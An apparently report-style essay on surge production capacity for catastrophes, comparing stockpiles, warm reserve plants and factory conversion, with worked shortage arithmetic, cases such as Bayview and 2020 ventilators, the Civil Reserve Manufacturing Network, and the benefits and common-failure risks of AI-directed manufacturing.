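# Surge production capacity as a defence against catastrophe, and the role of AI in it

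## What surge capacity is and how an emergency tests it

Surge production capacity is the extra output of a good that a society can reach within a stated time after an emergency begins. The good might be a vaccine, an artillery shell, a ventilator, a power transformer or a staple food. The definition includes a time because almost any quantity is reachable eventually, but factories that can add a million masks a week within a month are far more useful in an epidemic than factories that need two years. Military planners have worked on the problem longest, and their standard case is the American mobilization of the Second World War. Public-health planners took it up as well because of the Covid-19 pandemic. A newer question is how much artificial intelligence could speed up such production, and what would happen if the AI failed.

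A stockpile, unlike reserve production capacity, consists of finished goods made and stored before an emergency. *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (US National Academies, 2022) compares the two by cost and time. The owner of a stockpile pays in advance for the factory, materials, labour and storage, and has the goods at once when an emergency happens. The owner of reserve capacity pays in advance only for the plant and equipment, buys materials and labour if an emergency happens, and then has to wait while production starts.

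Ordinary spare capacity is the capacity that factories leave unused on a normal day. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capacity Utilization* series defines capacity as the output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule. By that measure, American manufacturers ran at 75.8 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so in principle they could raise output by about a third. But this spare capacity is for the goods those factories already make, and an idle furniture line can't relieve a shortage of antibiotics unless someone can convert it.

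Surge capacity meets demand that may be gone in eighteen months, whereas long-term growth raises output over years for a market that firms expect to last. Surge capacity can also raise output only so far. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington expects a long war with China to require far more than surge capacity can produce, so it urges the Defense Department to plan for industrial mobilization, the redirection of a large part of the economy to emergency production.

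"Civilisational defence" here means protection against emergencies large enough to threaten a society's basic functions: a severe pandemic, a major war, the loss of infrastructure such as the power grid, or a collapse of harvests. "Defence" is a slightly loose word. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides a society's ways of limiting harm from AI into avoidance, defence and remedy, and puts backup infrastructure and rapid repair under remedy. Emergency production also belongs under remedy, because it limits the damage after a pandemic or war has started and does not prevent either one.

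These emergencies are hard to prepare for because they are both very large and very rare. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethinking Industry's Role in a National Emergency* reports an average of 440,000 US hospital admissions a year for flu in the decade before Covid-19, and 4.1 million for Covid-19 in 2020. The article suggests planning for demand to reach twice its normal level every two or three years, three to four times normal every five to ten years, and ten times normal once in 20 to 40 years. Markets do not provide this capacity unprompted because a firm that built for the tenfold year would leave most of its plant idle for decades.

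### The arithmetic of a shortage

Colonel Winfield Scott of the US Army described the basic planning problem in *The D to P Concept* (1970). D-day is the day fighting begins, and P-day is the day production of an item catches up with consumption. Stocks have to cover the shortfall between the two. On Scott's account, storing enough for a whole war is a bet that the war will be short, and producing at wartime rates in peacetime could bankrupt the country. The remaining option is to combine stocks with production that can grow.

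A simple model needs four numbers. Demand exceeds output by G units a week. New capacity takes L weeks to start, after which weekly output rises by r units each week. The stock on D-day is S units. Here S is smaller than G times L, so the stock runs out before the first new unit arrives.

During the delay the country falls short by G every week, or GL in all. During the ramp the gap shrinks in a straight line from G to zero, which takes G/r weeks. The shortfall over that time is the area of a triangle with height G and base G/r, which is G²/(2r). Subtracting the stock gives:

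Total unmet demand = G²/(2r) + GL − S

Suppose hospitals are short of 80 crates of a drug each week, and the reserve holds 400 crates. New production lines take 12 weeks to start, after which their weekly output rises by 10 crates every week. The reserve runs out after five weeks, and for the next seven weeks hospitals are short of all 80 crates. The shortage then shrinks as output grows, and ends in week 20. The table shows this result and how it changes if planners improve one number at a time.

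| Case | Shortfall during delay | Shortfall during ramp | Stock | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 960 | 320 | 400 | 880 |
| Delay halved to 6 weeks | 480 | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| Stock doubled to 800 | 960 | 320 | 800 | 480 |
| Ramp doubled to 20 a week | 960 | 160 | 400 | 720 |

Halving the delay helps most, since every week cut from it saves 80 crates, and doubling the speed of the ramp helps least. That ranking depends on the numbers chosen. Doubling the speed of the ramp helps more than halving the delay whenever L is below G/(2r), which is four weeks in this example, so the speed of growth matters more for a factory that can start almost at once. The formula also leaves out cost. If a crate in storage is cheap and a faster start is expensive, the stock may be the better buy even though it comes second in the table.

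Unmet demand grows faster than the gap, because G is squared in the formula. If the hospitals turn out to need 160 extra crates a week instead of 80, unmet demand rises from 880 to 2,800. A planner who underestimates the gap by half will therefore underestimate the shortage by a factor of more than three.

The country would need 1,280 crates in stock on D-day to meet every order in the starting case. Scott argued that this figure depends mostly on the state of the factories. A hot base already produces at the wartime rate and needs no such stock. A warm base runs at a low rate with its staff in place. A cold base stands idle but maintained. A new or converted base does not exist until the emergency begins, so it requires the largest stock. A new plant can take years to build. Pfizer took five years and spent 600 million dollars on one American vaccine site, according to Shafira and McDonnell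 (2025), in *What We Know (and Don't Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*. Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, shortened the wait through at-risk manufacturing, which means building plants or making a product before anyone knows that the product works.

This formula simplifies real emergencies. Scott noted that consumption and production follow curves, not straight lines. The formula also gives a crate missing in week 6 the same weight as one missing in week 16, and it assumes that people use each unit once. Hospitals reuse ventilators, so the relevant figure is the largest number in use at the same time. Even so, such rough arithmetic would have been a useful warning in early 2020. The MIT Sloan Management Review article recounts estimates of American need as high as 115,000 additional ventilators. The national stockpile held 12,700, more than 2,000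 of them unusable, and the world's manufacturers together could make 40,000 to 45,000 a year. Even if every one of those new machines had gone to the United States, filling the gap would have taken more than two years.

### The scarcest input sets the output

So far this section has treated production as a single quantity that starts late and then grows, but actual products are made from several inputs. Where a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the input in shortest supply relative to need limits output, and any surplus of the others goes unused. The number of units the factory can make is found by dividing the available amount of each input by the amount one unit requires and taking the smallest result.

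A vaccine maker with enough bulk vaccine for 100 million doses a month, stoppers for 80 million and vials for 60 million can produce only 60 million doses a month. A second bulk plant would not raise output, and doubling the supply of vials would raise it only to 80 million, because stoppers would then run out first. The supply of each input also starts to grow after a different delay and grows at a different rate, so whichever input is scarcest at the time limits output. Scott noted that a gun and its ammunition can likewise have different P-days, and an army needs both.

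One specialist interviewed by Shafira and McDonnell said that vaccines have 200 to 300 components, which are very hard to track. In February 2021, the European Commission set up a task force to expand Covid-19 vaccine production. It helped manufacturers with about 150 bottlenecks, according to the OECD's *Developing additional crisis capabilities*. The missing items included bioreactor bags, vials, syringes and the lipids that carry mRNA.

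Spare capacity at the last step is therefore of little use on its own. The National Academies conclude that a country needs either spare capacity at every stage of the supply chain or a stock of ingredients and components large enough to supply the stage that has it. If a crisis closes borders, a plant that fills vials at home but imports the active ingredient can operate only until its stock runs out.

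The rule holds strictly only where the proportions are fixed. Engineers can sometimes substitute another part, and doctors another drug. Users can also make supplies last longer. If emergency rules let nurses wear each mask five times instead of once, they need only a fifth as many. Reuse can relieve a shortage more in a week than a new factory does in a year, though it is somewhat less safe.

### Counting capacity

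All of this depends on how much the factories can make, which nobody quite knows for vaccines. Shafira and McDonnell reviewed 17 major studies and found that authors used "manufacturing capacity" to mean production volume, the ability to surge, the filling of vials or the ability to switch between types of vaccine, often without saying which. Authors also differed in whether they counted doses, vials or the people a supply would cover. The Center for Global Development's *Assessing Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, a shorter companion to that review, adds that some agencies report a theoretical maximum while others report last year's production, which leaves out surge capacity.

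These differences are large enough to ruin a plan. Most of the studies report the theoretical maximum, but realistic output is typically 40 to 60 percent lower because of maintenance, changeovers between products and variable yields. In the worked example, if the new lines have a theoretical maximum of 80 crates a week but make only 32 to 48, hospitals stay short by 32 to 48 crates every week for as long as the emergency lasts. The formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the ramp reaches G. Manufacturers may also have a commercial reason to overstate capacity in surveys, since a factory close to its limit looks less reliable to prospective clients.

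Published estimates of surge capacity are few and uncertain. One put the world's potential output of pandemic flu vaccine in 2019 at 8.26 billion doses in the best case and 4.13 billion in a more moderate one, and both figures assumed that money and raw materials would not limit production. Several of the specialists consulted for the review would rather replace the single number with a measure of how quickly the system responds.

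Every quarter, the US government asks about 7,500 establishments how much they produced, how much they could produce at full capacity, and how much they could produce in a national emergency, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. The bureau's *Glossary* defines full capacity as assuming normal and realistic operation of the machinery already in place. Its *Survey of Plant Capacity* (2003) defined emergency production as the most a plant could sustain for a year or more. The Defense Department uses the results to judge whether industry could meet demand in an emergency.

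Separating the three figures removes much of the confusion found in the vaccine studies, but not the bottleneck problem. A hundred plants may each truthfully report that they could double production, yet be counting on the same supplier of valves. The Census Bureau also collects these answers as market values, and a plant with several products bases its estimate on the most expensive one, so a health ministry cannot use the total to work out how many bags of saline to expect by March.

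### Three degrees of AI direction

AI-directed manufacturing means production in which AI systems decide what factories make, where, when or how, regardless of whether people or robots do the physical work. A robot arm that repeats a fixed program does not qualify. Arrangements vary widely in how much decision-making people leave to AI, and people arguing about the term misunderstand each other when one side has a forecasting tool in mind and the other an unstaffed plant.

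At the lowest degree, the AI advises planners by forecasting demand, flagging the component likely to run out next and proposing orders, and a person decides. The vaccine specialists asked for something close to this when they told Shafira and McDonnell that early warnings of bottlenecks would help them more than lists of factories. In the shortage formula, good advice makes the estimate of G more accurate and can shorten the part of L that officials spend working out what to do.

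The next degree is scheduling production, where the AI assigns orders, materials and shifts to particular lines and managers handle exceptions. This would probably help factories increase output faster, because a good schedule sends the scarcest input to wherever it yields most. At the highest degree, the AI controls machines directly, for example by setting the temperature of a bioreactor or the path of a cutting tool, which may raise both speed and yield. At either degree, the supply of inputs such as vials still limits production.

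The harm a mistake can do changes along the same scale. Someone may catch a bad forecast before acting on it. A bad schedule can waste a week's supply of a scarce material before a manager notices, and a bad command to a machine can spoil a batch within minutes. Bernardi and colleagues give a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of three example threats. They were writing about society at large, not factories, and made no claim about how likely this threat is. Still, their concern about growing reliance on AI applies more to scheduling and machine control than to advice, since people who no longer make these decisions every day may be slow to take them over again in an emergency.

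There are four views on how a society should prepare. The oldest is that governments should pay for reserve plants and stocks, because nothing built after the emergency begins will arrive in time. Advocates of conversion say that ordinary factories already have most of the machines and skilled workers a country will need, and should be prepared to switch products. A third group expects the largest gains from letting AI direct production, since it could plan, schedule and run factories faster than people can. Critics of this approach warn that if many factories depend on the same AI, one fault or attack could stop them all when they are needed.

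## The case for reserve plants and stockpiles held ready

The oldest of the four views rests on lead times. A virus can cross the world in weeks, much faster than a factory can triple its vaccine output. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a white paper from Emergent BioSolutions, which makes vaccines and antitoxins for governments, gives lead times for a manufacturer that already has a licensed product and a working plant. Hiring enough people to triple the workforce takes 8 to 12 months, and fully qualifying them can take up to two years. Sterile vials, stoppers and filters take 12 to 18 months to arrive, often from a single approved supplier. Emergent took these figures from its own records, and it has an interest in long estimates because it sells to government stockpiles. Even so, the estimates are much shorter than the five years Pfizer needed for one new American site.

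In the previous section's worked example, hospitals are short of 80 crates a week. Over a one-year delay, they would fall 4,160 crates short, about ten times the reserve of 400. Either the reserve has to be far larger or the plant has to exist before the emergency.

Private firms won't build that plant on their own. It would sit idle for decades, and they have to expect governments and public opinion to hold the price down once a pandemic comes. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) found that Covid-19 vaccines sold for 6 to 40 dollars a course, a small fraction of what early vaccination was worth to society. A firm paid by the course also has little reason to hurry, because it earns the same revenue if it builds a small plant and takes longer to fill the order. Castillo and colleagues therefore urged governments to buy capacity itself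 and to write it into their contracts.

### What advance capacity is worth

Castillo and colleagues valued capacity by assuming that the pandemic cost the world 1 trillion dollars a month. This is twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, because they also wanted to count damage to health and education. On this assumption, plants able to make 3 billion courses a year in early 2021 were worth 17.4 trillion dollars, or about 5,800 dollars for each course of yearly capacity.

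That average overstates the value of adding capacity, since the first courses protect the people at greatest risk. Another billion courses of yearly capacity would have been worth 989 dollars a course if it had started in April 2021, and 576 dollars if it had started in July. The least favourable published case assumes 4 billion courses of capacity already in place and a July start, and counts only economic output as a benefit. The value then drops to 129 dollars, still more than three times the highest price paid. But all these figures are for a pandemic already under way, and a government deciding in a year without one has to allow for the chance that none comes for a long time.

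In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate the expected loss from pandemics at 712 billion dollars a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths. They valued each life at 1.3 million dollars and added lost output and lost schooling. To estimate the risk, they used a record of epidemics since 1600 for the ratio of large epidemics to small ones, and the latest 20 years of that record for how often epidemics of any size now occur. Together these imply a chance of about 1 percent a year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19.

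Their proposed reserve could make 24 billion vaccine courses a year, about three for every person alive. It has to be this large to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months when nobody knows beforehand which type of vaccine will work. They assume that only 30 percent of the capacity will be committed to a successful vaccine when regulators approve it, and that another 40 percent can switch over after two to six months. The reserve would cost 60 billion dollars to build, at 1.50 dollars per course of yearly capacity for mRNA vaccines and 3 dollars for other types. Upkeep would cost about 5 billion dollars a year.

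The model compares the reserve with a crash programme that begins when the pandemic does and can install at most 4.5 billion courses of yearly capacity. The reserve reaches its target about seven months sooner. Its estimated extra benefit is 539 billion dollars and its estimated extra cost is 35 billion, for a net gain of 504 billion. These estimates count only the next serious pandemic and discount future sums by 4 percent a year.

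Glennerster and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time, and the gain never fell below 288 billion dollars. But several assumptions could be wrong at once, and one looks especially generous. It is that the plants recover 70 percent of their costs between pandemics by making routine vaccines for pharmaceutical firms. It is hard to see who would rent enough capacity to make three courses of vaccine a year for everyone on Earth. The table below applies their cost formula without any rental income, then adds two further pieces of bad luck. Amounts are in billions of 2021 dollars, and the reworked rows are rounded to the nearest ten.

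| Assumptions | Extra benefit | Extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 539 | 35 | 504 |
| No rent between pandemics | 540 | 140 | 400 |
| No rent, and an even chance that the whole reserve fails | 270 | 140 | 130 |
| No rent, an even chance of failure, and pandemics half as likely | 170 | 160 | 10 |

This calculation assumes that if the reserve fails, the world can fall back on the crash programme. The reserve is still worth having if it earns no rent and also has a 50% chance of failing, but with all three changes it roughly breaks even. The proposal is therefore robust, though less so than testing each change separately suggests.

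A smaller reserve might be better value. Half the capacity would cost half as much, 30 billion dollars, and on the original assumptions would still bring 60 percent of the benefit, a gain of 303 billion dollars. It would also be easier to rent out. A country could benefit without waiting for a global agreement, too. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain 61 billion dollars by building a reserve for only its own population.

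### Inventory, capacity and capability

A reserve can include more than plants. In the MIT Sloan Management Review article, the supply-chain researchers ManMohan Sodhi and Christopher Tang distinguish inventory, capacity and capability. Inventory is a stockpile. Capacity is production that an existing manufacturer has agreed, for a fee, to make available at short notice. Capability, which is further from a finished product, consists of tested designs, known suppliers and a group of firms, some from other industries, that have prepared to create new capacity together.

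Stockpiles, reserved capacity and a prepared group of firms each suit a different size of emergency. A stockpile sized for a severe flu season gets regular use. Goods stockpiled for a three- or fourfold surge would mostly go unused as they aged, and reserving the capacity to make them costs less. For the rare tenfold surge, even reserved capacity becomes too expensive, because machines and designs go out of date while the owner waits. Sodhi and Tang would therefore keep the American ventilator stockpile near its pre-Covid-19 size, but fill it with full-featured machines that all work the same way and share parts. Manufacturers under contract would supply the next batches, and the prepared group of firms would step in only if those were not enough.

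*Preparedness with a System Integrating Inventory, Capacity, and Capability for Future Pandemics* (Musen, Sodhi and colleagues, 2023) finds that adding reserve capacity is worthwhile only if it costs less than holding inventory. Adding capability is worthwhile only if its cost, divided by the share of that capability that becomes working production, is below the cost of reserving capacity.

Suppose reserving the capacity to make one mask costs 5 cents and developing the capability to make one costs 2 cents. If half of the capability turns into working production, each usable mask costs 4 cents and the planner should invest in capability. If only a quarter does, each costs 8 cents and reserved capacity is cheaper. When the share is uncertain, the planner should rely less on capability, hold more stock and reserve more capacity. The share can be low in practice. The American stockpile had an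 estimated 140,000 ventilators by September 2020, after a hurried effort that drew in other industries, but physicians considered half of them unsuitable for the kind of acute respiratory illness Covid-19 causes.

Capability is also slower than stocks or reserved capacity. In the model of Musen and colleagues, it produces nothing until the second of two periods, so all supply in the first period has to come from the other two.

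### Masks, tests and respirators

Early in a pandemic, simple goods such as masks and test kits may matter more than ventilators or even vaccines. *A System Dynamics to Optimize Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Response* (2026) models how quantities such as infections, hospital admissions and supplies affect one another over time. It fits the model to Britain's first wave of Covid-19, from February to November 2020, then applies it to "Disease X", a hypothetical severe pandemic. In the simulation, relying mainly on lockdowns contained the disease only if the restrictions began early and lasted long, at great economic cost. Early local production of masks and test kits lowered the peaks of infections and hospital admissions, reduced deaths and allowed shorter, looser lockdowns.

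The simulation also produced weekly targets for masks, vaccine doses and ventilators, which industrial planners need and seldom get from health ministries. CSaP, the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, has published an analysis with a similar order of priority, in which masks and sanitiser for households come first because preventing infections reduces the later demand for ventilators and intensive care staff.

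These results come from a model and depend on how well masks work and how many people wear them. They don't show that local factories are better than a stockpile, because a large enough stock of masks could bring the same early benefit. Local production becomes decisive when the stock runs out or exporting countries close their borders.

A much worse pandemic could leave the factories themselves without workers. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12 percent, and by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues treat this as a small warning of how a highly contagious and highly lethal virus might disrupt food and water supplies. Several of them work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED),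 which studies how to feed people through global catastrophes.

Disposable N95 masks would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu. Workers would need elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, or powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many of these the United States could hand out in the first three months, before new production had time to grow. Their central estimates for three sources add up to about 6 million: about 280,000 elastomeric respirators in the national stockpile, 690,000 respirators of both types with makers and sellers, and almost 5 million in private firms that use them for industrial work. Hospitals hold some more, and the armed forces might add between 150,000 and 1.7 million masks.

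The country may have as many as 45 million vital workers, who keep society's basic functions going and cannot work from home. So there might be one suitable respirator for every six or seven of them. Because private firms own most of the supply, the cheapest first step is a plan for borrowing it. Mulhall and colleagues also recommend cleaner indoor air, altered shifts and safe housing at the workplace, which would all reduce the need for respirators.

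ALLFED also works on a catastrophe that no reserve of idle plants could cover. A large nuclear war or volcanic eruption could dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests on every continent at once, so no country could make up its shortfall with imports. ALLFED's researchers have proposed converting paper mills to make sugar from wood, and growing edible bacteria on natural gas. Nobody is going to keep a second food industry idle for such an event. Governments can instead prepare the conversion plans in advance and store food, which has to last until the converted plants are producing.

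### How reserves decay

The main objection to holding reserves is that they deteriorate when unused, and the United States has an expensive example. In 2012, after the 2009 flu pandemic exposed weaknesses in vaccine supply, the Department of Health and Human Services set up three standby centres to make vaccines and drugs in an emergency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted nearly $440 million in initial contracts for the centres and a network of filling plants.

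The centres had little to do before Covid-19. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the department paid them to make only small batches of drug substances for other manufacturers. GAO concluded that this underuse kept them from fully developing their capabilities and affected the production of Covid-19 vaccines. Texas A&M CIADM, one of the three, calls the decision to create it an important success, and the government turned to it in 2020. By then, CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* reported, the department was moving to a replacement programme.

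Emergent ran another of the three, the Bayview plant in Baltimore. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes the plant's history. In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract that required it to keep its reserved capacity ready for production to the legal standard. A month earlier, federal inspectors had found that employees lacked training for their work. Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that he had been warning senior colleagues about quality "for a few years".

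Emergent filled the plant with temporary workers, most of whom had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November 2020 it abandoned or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because of microbial contamination, which AstraZeneca's team traced partly to poor cleaning. In March 2021 Emergent told the health department that cross-contamination at the plant, involving that vaccine and Johnson & Johnson's, had affected millions of doses. The government stopped production from April to July. Regulators eventually released more than 180 million doses, but by August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the number wasted at 525 million. Emergent had received 330 million dollars before the government ended the contract.

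Bayview had the building and the equipment but lacked a workforce used to making vaccine at commercial scale, and a plant that has made only small batches for years can't build one in a few weeks of hiring. Still, underuse explains only part of the failure. Executives promoted the plant while doubting its quality systems, and officials hired it after their own inspectors had found serious faults. The readiness clause in the contract did little because nobody had enforced it in the years before.

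Other reserves have declined with less public attention. The national stockpile cut ventilator maintenance to save money. American firms that began making masks during Covid-19 lost their customers once the shortage passed. IndustryWeek's *There Are Better Ways to Build a Domestic PPE Supply Chain* cites an estimate that up to 10 of 29 domestic manufacturers had stopped production by September 2021. By 2022, owners of mRNA production lines were reportedly closing some of them. In late 2025, Shafira and McDonnell were still calling for new incentives to pay for surge capacity between crises.

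### Keeping a reserve warm

Supporters of reserves reply that a plant should never stand idle. Glennerster and colleagues propose paying owners a yearly fee to reserve capacity and encouraging them to make other vaccines on the same lines, which keeps staff in practice and reveals faults early. Shafira and McDonnell agree that mothballed lines cannot respond quickly, and recommend that countries pool their purchases so that plants have steady orders. According to Emergent BioSolutions, American lawmakers have directed federal agencies to establish warm-base manufacturing. The European Union pays for "ever-warm" vaccine capacity through its EU FAB network.

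A reserve plant's everyday product has to be one that people can do without for a while. Very few plants that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid-19 vaccines, because health authorities did not want to interrupt the supply of childhood vaccines. The best everyday products are probably those that store well, so that a few months' stock can cover customers while the plant makes something else.

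Where no suitable product exists, a government can pay for readiness directly. IndustryWeek describes an options contract for masks, in which the government pays a firm up front to reserve some of its production. The payment helps the firm cover the cost of the extra capacity, and the government doesn't have to commit to buying masks it may never need. This is much cheaper than buying unwanted goods every year, but paying a firm merely to own machines would repeat the mistake made at Bayview.

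The fee should therefore depend on regular test runs. Sodhi and Tang suggest stress tests or competitions to check that a reserve can deliver the required quantity in time. In a convincing test, the plant would make a full-size batch with the staff and suppliers it would use in an emergency. The test would also take place years before an emergency. Inspectors found Bayview's faults in April 2020, but by then officials had little time to correct them or prepare another plant.

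Such tests could be worth a great deal. In the reworked estimate without rent, cutting the chance of failure from one half to one in ten raises the expected gain from about $130 billion to about $350 billion. A government could pay for many test batches with the difference.

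## The case for converting ordinary factories

Advocates of conversion want governments to rely mainly on ordinary factories, such as those that make car parts, rather than on reserve plants. A reserve plant costs the government money even in years when nothing goes wrong. An ordinary factory's customers pay for its machines and their replacements, so it costs the government nothing, and its staff get practice every working day. The usual precedent is the American car industry, which switched to making weapons in 1942.

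The best argument for converting ordinary factories is the size of the commercial economy. In *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain*, McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer (2026) describe American and allied commercial industry as orders of magnitude larger than the US military's peacetime demand. They cite an Air Force programme in which the supplier TRW made a circuit card for the F-22 fighter on a production line for car parts. TRW reported that two shifts at the plant could make every card the F-22 would need over its life, including spares. According to the White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base*, total American industrial production has risen 60 percent since 1991, while output of defence and space equipment has risen only modestly.

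Supporters of conversion disagree about how much the state should do. Some would leave conversion to firms, prices and foreign trade. Others want governments to choose factories in advance, give them drawings and pay them to prepare.

### Leaving conversion to the market

The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, bases its case on the record of 2020, drawing on a study by the US International Trade Commission. American makers of N95 masks, which fit closely and filter out fine particles, supplied 80 percent of the US market in 2019, at about 30 million masks a month. By the end of 2020 they had raised output sixfold. Supplies of medicines and medical devices held up well, and imports filled many of the remaining gaps. Most of the extra domestic production came without government support.

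Cato therefore wants governments to cut tariffs on medical goods and factory inputs, sign trade agreements with allies, and repeal rules that proved unnecessary when officials suspended them. It opposes paying for spare factories. Many industries make a profit only when running at around 80 percent of capacity, so a country that kept pandemic-sized plants would either lose money on them or make far more masks than the world needs. Cato also doubts that officials can predict which product the next emergency will require.

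The same figures also show a weakness in the argument. American demand for N95 masks rose as much as tenfold in the summer of 2020. Firms that had met 80 percent of normal demand and then raised output sixfold could meet only 48 percent of demand at ten times the normal level, and they didn't reach that output until months after the peak. Cato accepts that there were shortages in the first half of the year and says that later supplies mostly relieved them, but those supplies came too late for nurses who needed masks in April.

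Redirecting existing masks might have helped sooner than converting factories. American firms made 30 million masks a month in 2019, of which medical staff needed only about 3 million. In principle, sending the whole supply to hospitals would have given them ten times their usual number.

The market version also depends on open borders and on buyers who can pay more when goods run short. A war can remove both conditions, because the enemy may supply a vital input and the government is usually the only buyer of weapons. The state therefore needs to do more to organise conversion in wartime.

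### The steps of a conversion

A firm that converts its factory needs a buyer, design data, tools, suitable materials, trained staff and approval to sell the product. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *How can we mass produce the supplies needed to fight COVID-19?* (2020) explains why each can cause a delay.

A firm first needs a buyer, because converting means it has to stop making something profitable without knowing how long the emergency will last. If many firms convert at once, they may also produce too much. A government can reduce the firms' risk by promising to buy the output and stockpile any surplus.

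Design data includes the drawings, parts list and test methods. An established manufacturer often owns this data and may be reluctant to help firms that could become competitors. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy suggests using temporary licences or designs whose patents have expired. McGrath and colleagues note that technical data for weapons has tended to go out of date quickly, so even a government with the right to share the data may hold a useless copy.

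The firm then needs new moulds, fixtures and test equipment, which typically take several weeks for a complex product, and sometimes months. Materials can take just as long, because the firm has no history with the suppliers and is competing with every other firm that is converting. In early 2020, factory closures disrupted supplies of aluminium and pneumatic fittings for medical devices. Staff can learn to make a simple product with some extra training, but for a complex one the firm usually needs a partner that already knows the work.

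Certification comes near the end. Inspectors have to approve sample parts, and the firm must show that its whole production line gives consistent results. In 2020 regulators relaxed some rules, but ventilators still had to meet strict standards.

Some of these steps can happen at the same time, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. Suppose a maker of fuel pumps agrees to make a medical pump. It gets the drawings in 2 weeks. It then orders tools, which take 10 weeks to arrive, and approved plastic, which takes 14, and trains its staff for 6 weeks while it waits. Trial batches and certification take another 8 weeks, so the first pumps leave the factory in week 24.

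Paying extra for faster tools would not get the pumps made any sooner, because the plastic arrives last. If the government had stored some of the plastic beforehand, the schedule would depend on the tools, and the first pumps would leave the factory in week 20. If the drawings, tools, plastic and approval were ready in advance, only the 6 weeks of training would remain. The strongest case for state-organised conversion is that most of the delay comes from work that firms could do before an emergency.

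### Masks and ventilators in 2020

Cloth masks were among the easiest products for manufacturers to switch to. Anyone with a sewing machine and some cotton could make one, and nobody had to certify it. Sellers on the craft website Etsy sold 12 million masks in April 2020. Cloth masks protected less well than N95s, but they became available within weeks.

N95 masks were harder to make. They are quick to cut, fold and weld, but their filter layer is a melt-blown plastic fabric that requires specialised machines. This fabric ran short in 2020, and clothing factories could do little about it. N95s also need approval, because users cannot see whether a mask filters properly.

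A ventilator has far more parts than a mask, and a faulty ventilator can kill the patient. New York had announced by 1 May 2020 that ventilators from carmakers would not arrive in time, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy. The British government had reportedly cancelled an order for ventilators from converted plants because the machines would not perform as required.

Some later efforts did better. General Motors worked with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and based production on an existing Ventec machine. It delivered 30,000 ventilators by the start of September 2020.

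By the summer, however, doctors had found that they needed fewer ventilators than they had expected. Converted factories went on making large numbers of them under government orders after most of the need had passed, and the Cato Institute cites reports that machines were piling up or going to countries that could not use them. A conversion contract should therefore let the government stop production as well as start it.

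### A reserve of commercial factories

The main American attempt to prepare conversions in advance is the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network. Congress created it in section 1841 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Manufacturing Dive compares it to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree to provide planes and crews to the military in a crisis. But most factories can't change products as easily as an airliner can switch from carrying tourists to carrying soldiers.

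The original proposal avoided this problem by choosing unusually flexible factories. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers urge Pentagon to establish dual-use factories aimed at scaling weapons development* describes a House committee's plan for factories that use AI-directed metal 3D printing to switch between commercial and military parts on the same day with the same tools. The idea came from Nathan Diller of Divergent, a company that makes parts this way. Diller testified that Divergent was already "printing hyper car frames in the morning and cruise missiles in the afternoon", according to *U.S. Congress Calls Out 3D Printing*. This is a vendor's claim. The committee's plan also covered only the structural parts of weapons, not the motor, electronics and explosives that a missile needs.

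The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, is building a network that is open to many more kinds of factory. Its web page, *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network (CRMN)*, invites commercial manufacturers to register their interest if they are willing to say they will convert their capacity for defence when called on.

McGinn, Buda and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing a Manufacturing Security Program*, report that participating firms would sign legally binding agreements. In return they might receive faster certification, money to test and modify their machines, or tools that the government buys and installs in their plants. The department was still working out these incentives in the spring of 2026. It also lacked a clear activation plan, which an official described as the hardest part.

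Accounts of the budget differ. McGrath and colleagues say the 2026 appropriations act provided $177 million, while Schadlow and Dressler, in *New Initiatives at the DoW's Office of Industrial Base Growth*, say Congress authorised $131 million. Even the larger sum would buy only about 40 of the Navy's long-range anti-ship missiles. It may pay for a useful trial, but it is far too little to prepare a large part of American industry.

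It is unclear how many firms have joined, because the department's page gives no membership figure and registering interest falls well short of signing an agreement. Congress wanted the department to certify the first factory in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The department plans to have agreements with at least two manufacturers by June 2027. *Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network Wants You; Where the Robots Reside* (Scimeca, De Lombaerde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the network was still advertising for members in October 2026.

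No commercial factory appears to have rehearsed a conversion under the network. The closest thing to a test was in July 2026, when the Navy and Marine Corps linked 3D-printing units on ships and on land to make drones and spare parts, but these units were already meant for military work. Defense Daily's *Navy, Marine Corps Experimenting With Large Scale Advanced Manufacturing Network During RIMPAC* (2026) reported that the organisers called it the department's largest exercise in advanced manufacturing. The Army plans to look for weak links in its supply chain early in 2027, through what it calls a "manufacturing rodeo". *Telle says Army will 'find the weak links'* (Lawrence, 2026) gave few details beyond a "race" between companies that already support the defence industry.

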